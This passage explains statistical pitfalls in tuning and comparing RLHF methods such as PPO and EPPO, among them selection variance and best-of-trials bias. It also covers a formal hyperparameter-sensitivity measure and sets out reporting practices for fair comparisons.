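Researchers often repeat a run with several random seeds and report the spread. The spread covers the randomness of training at the chosen settings, but it leaves out the randomness of the choice. With new seeds, the same search might have picked a different β. If *ĥ* stands for the settings that the search selects and *S* for the final score, the full variance is

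$$
\mathrm{Var}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(S\mid \hat h)\right]+\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[S\mid \hat h]\right)
$$

Repeating the winning run with new seeds measures only the variation between seeds and misses the variation in which setting the search selects. Suppose a search is equally likely to select a setting that averages 60 points or one that averages 64, and seeds add a standard deviation of 1 point to either. The error bar would show 1 point, but selection adds a standard deviation of 2 points, so the standard deviation for search and training together is √(1 + 4), or about 2.2 points.

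Choosing the best-scoring setting also inflates its reported score. If 16 settings are equally good and each run has random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the 16 will look 3.5 points better than it is, on average. A new method with 16 trials would then appear to beat an equally good baseline with one trial by 3.5 points. With eight trials against five, as for EPPO and PPO, the bias is only about 0.5 points at the same noise level. Rerunning the selected setting with new seeds removes the inflation if the reported score excludes the original run.

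When runs either succeed or fail outright, a few seeds also give a poor estimate of how often a method works. If two methods each succeed in half of their runs and researchers test each with three seeds, the number of successes will differ by two or more in 22 per cent of comparisons.

### A formal measure of sensitivity

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much a method loses when it has to use the same settings on every task. Let *s*(*m*, *e*, *h*) be the score of method *m* on task *e* with settings *h*, on a scale that is comparable across tasks. With |*E*| tasks, the sensitivity is

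$$
\Phi(m)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e}\max_h s(m,e,h)\;-\;\max_h\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e}s(m,e,h)
$$

The first term is the average score after tuning separately for each task. The second is the best average score from using the same settings on every task. The difference is never negative, and it is zero if the same settings are best for every task. The following invented example has two methods, two tasks and three values of β.

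| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.2 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, dialogue | 84 | 70 | 52 | 84 |
| Method A, summaries | 50 | 68 | 82 | 82 |
| **Method A, average** | 67 | 69 | 67 | 83 separately, 69 shared |
| Method B, dialogue | 72 | 76 | 73 | 76 |
| Method B, summaries | 69 | 74 | 75 | 75 |
| **Method B, average** | 70.5 | 75 | 74 | 75.5 separately, 75 shared |

Method A has a sensitivity of 14, and method B has a sensitivity of 0.5. A scores 7.5 points higher than B when each task gets its own search, but 6 points lower when both tasks must use the same β. A therefore suits a team with one important task and money for a search, while B suits a team that will reuse its settings on new tasks.

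The same calculation can be applied to PPO in the EPPO experiments, taking PPO's score as 100 minus EPPO's. PPO's best scores are 34.5 on AlpacaFarm at β = 0.01 and 30.5 on summaries at β = 0.1, which average 32.5. The best single β for both tasks is 0.01, with an average score of 31. PPO's sensitivity to β is therefore only 1.5 points, even though the best β differs tenfold between the tasks, because 0.01 works reasonably well on both.

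A method can have low sensitivity and still perform poorly. For example, one that scores 40 on every task at every setting has a sensitivity of zero. The measure also depends on the range searched. If the table contained only β = 0.05, both methods would seem completely insensitive. Noise raises measured sensitivity, because taking a separate maximum for each task gives more chances to pick a score that is high by luck. With two tasks, three equally good settings and a noise level of 4 points, the expected sensitivity is about 1 point even if the true value is zero.

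### What a fair comparison should report

The four recent experiments with sweeps disclose more than many papers do, but each one fixed settings that could affect its comparison.

| Work | Reward | Settings varied | Some settings kept fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Learned from human preferences | β for PPO, penalty weight for EPPO | Learning rates, λ, clip ratio, temperature |
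| *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* | Learned from preferences | β and learning rate for both methods, λ for KLQ | γ, batch size, passes per batch |
| Prabhakar and colleagues | Ratings from a teacher model | Samples per query, temperature, KL weight, entropy bonus | Learning rate, batch size |
| Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues | Verifiable | Group size, learning rate, optimiser, KL penalty, model size and others | Temperature, updates per batch |

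A fair comparison gives each method a similar search budget and reports it in runs or computing time. Equal trial counts are only a rough guide, because a method with one important setting needs fewer trials than a method with four. The ranges searched matter as much as the number of values tried. If the best value lies at the edge of a range, the search should continue past it. The learning rate should be tuned for each method, because a rate tuned for one can make another perform worse.

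The report should name the score used to select the settings and the data behind it, and keep both separate from the final test. It should also give results for the rejected settings, so that readers can see whether performance stays high near the chosen settings or drops sharply, and can choose differently if their priorities differ. For RLHF, readers also need each run's final KL divergence and gold score, as well as the reward spread, reference model and form of penalty, which they need to interpret β.

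The headline result should come from fresh seeds at the selected settings, with the number of failed runs reported alongside the average. Repeating the whole search would also capture the uncertainty from tuning, but few teams have enough compute to do this for large models. Rerunning the two or three best settings of each method takes less compute and shows whether the methods rank the same way in every pairing of those settings. Small models need little compute for reruns. Prabhakar and colleagues' default student run took just under five hours on one GPU, so three new seeds at each of their five KL weights, including zero, would have taken about 73 GPU-hours, compared with the roughly 190 they had already used to train the teacher once.
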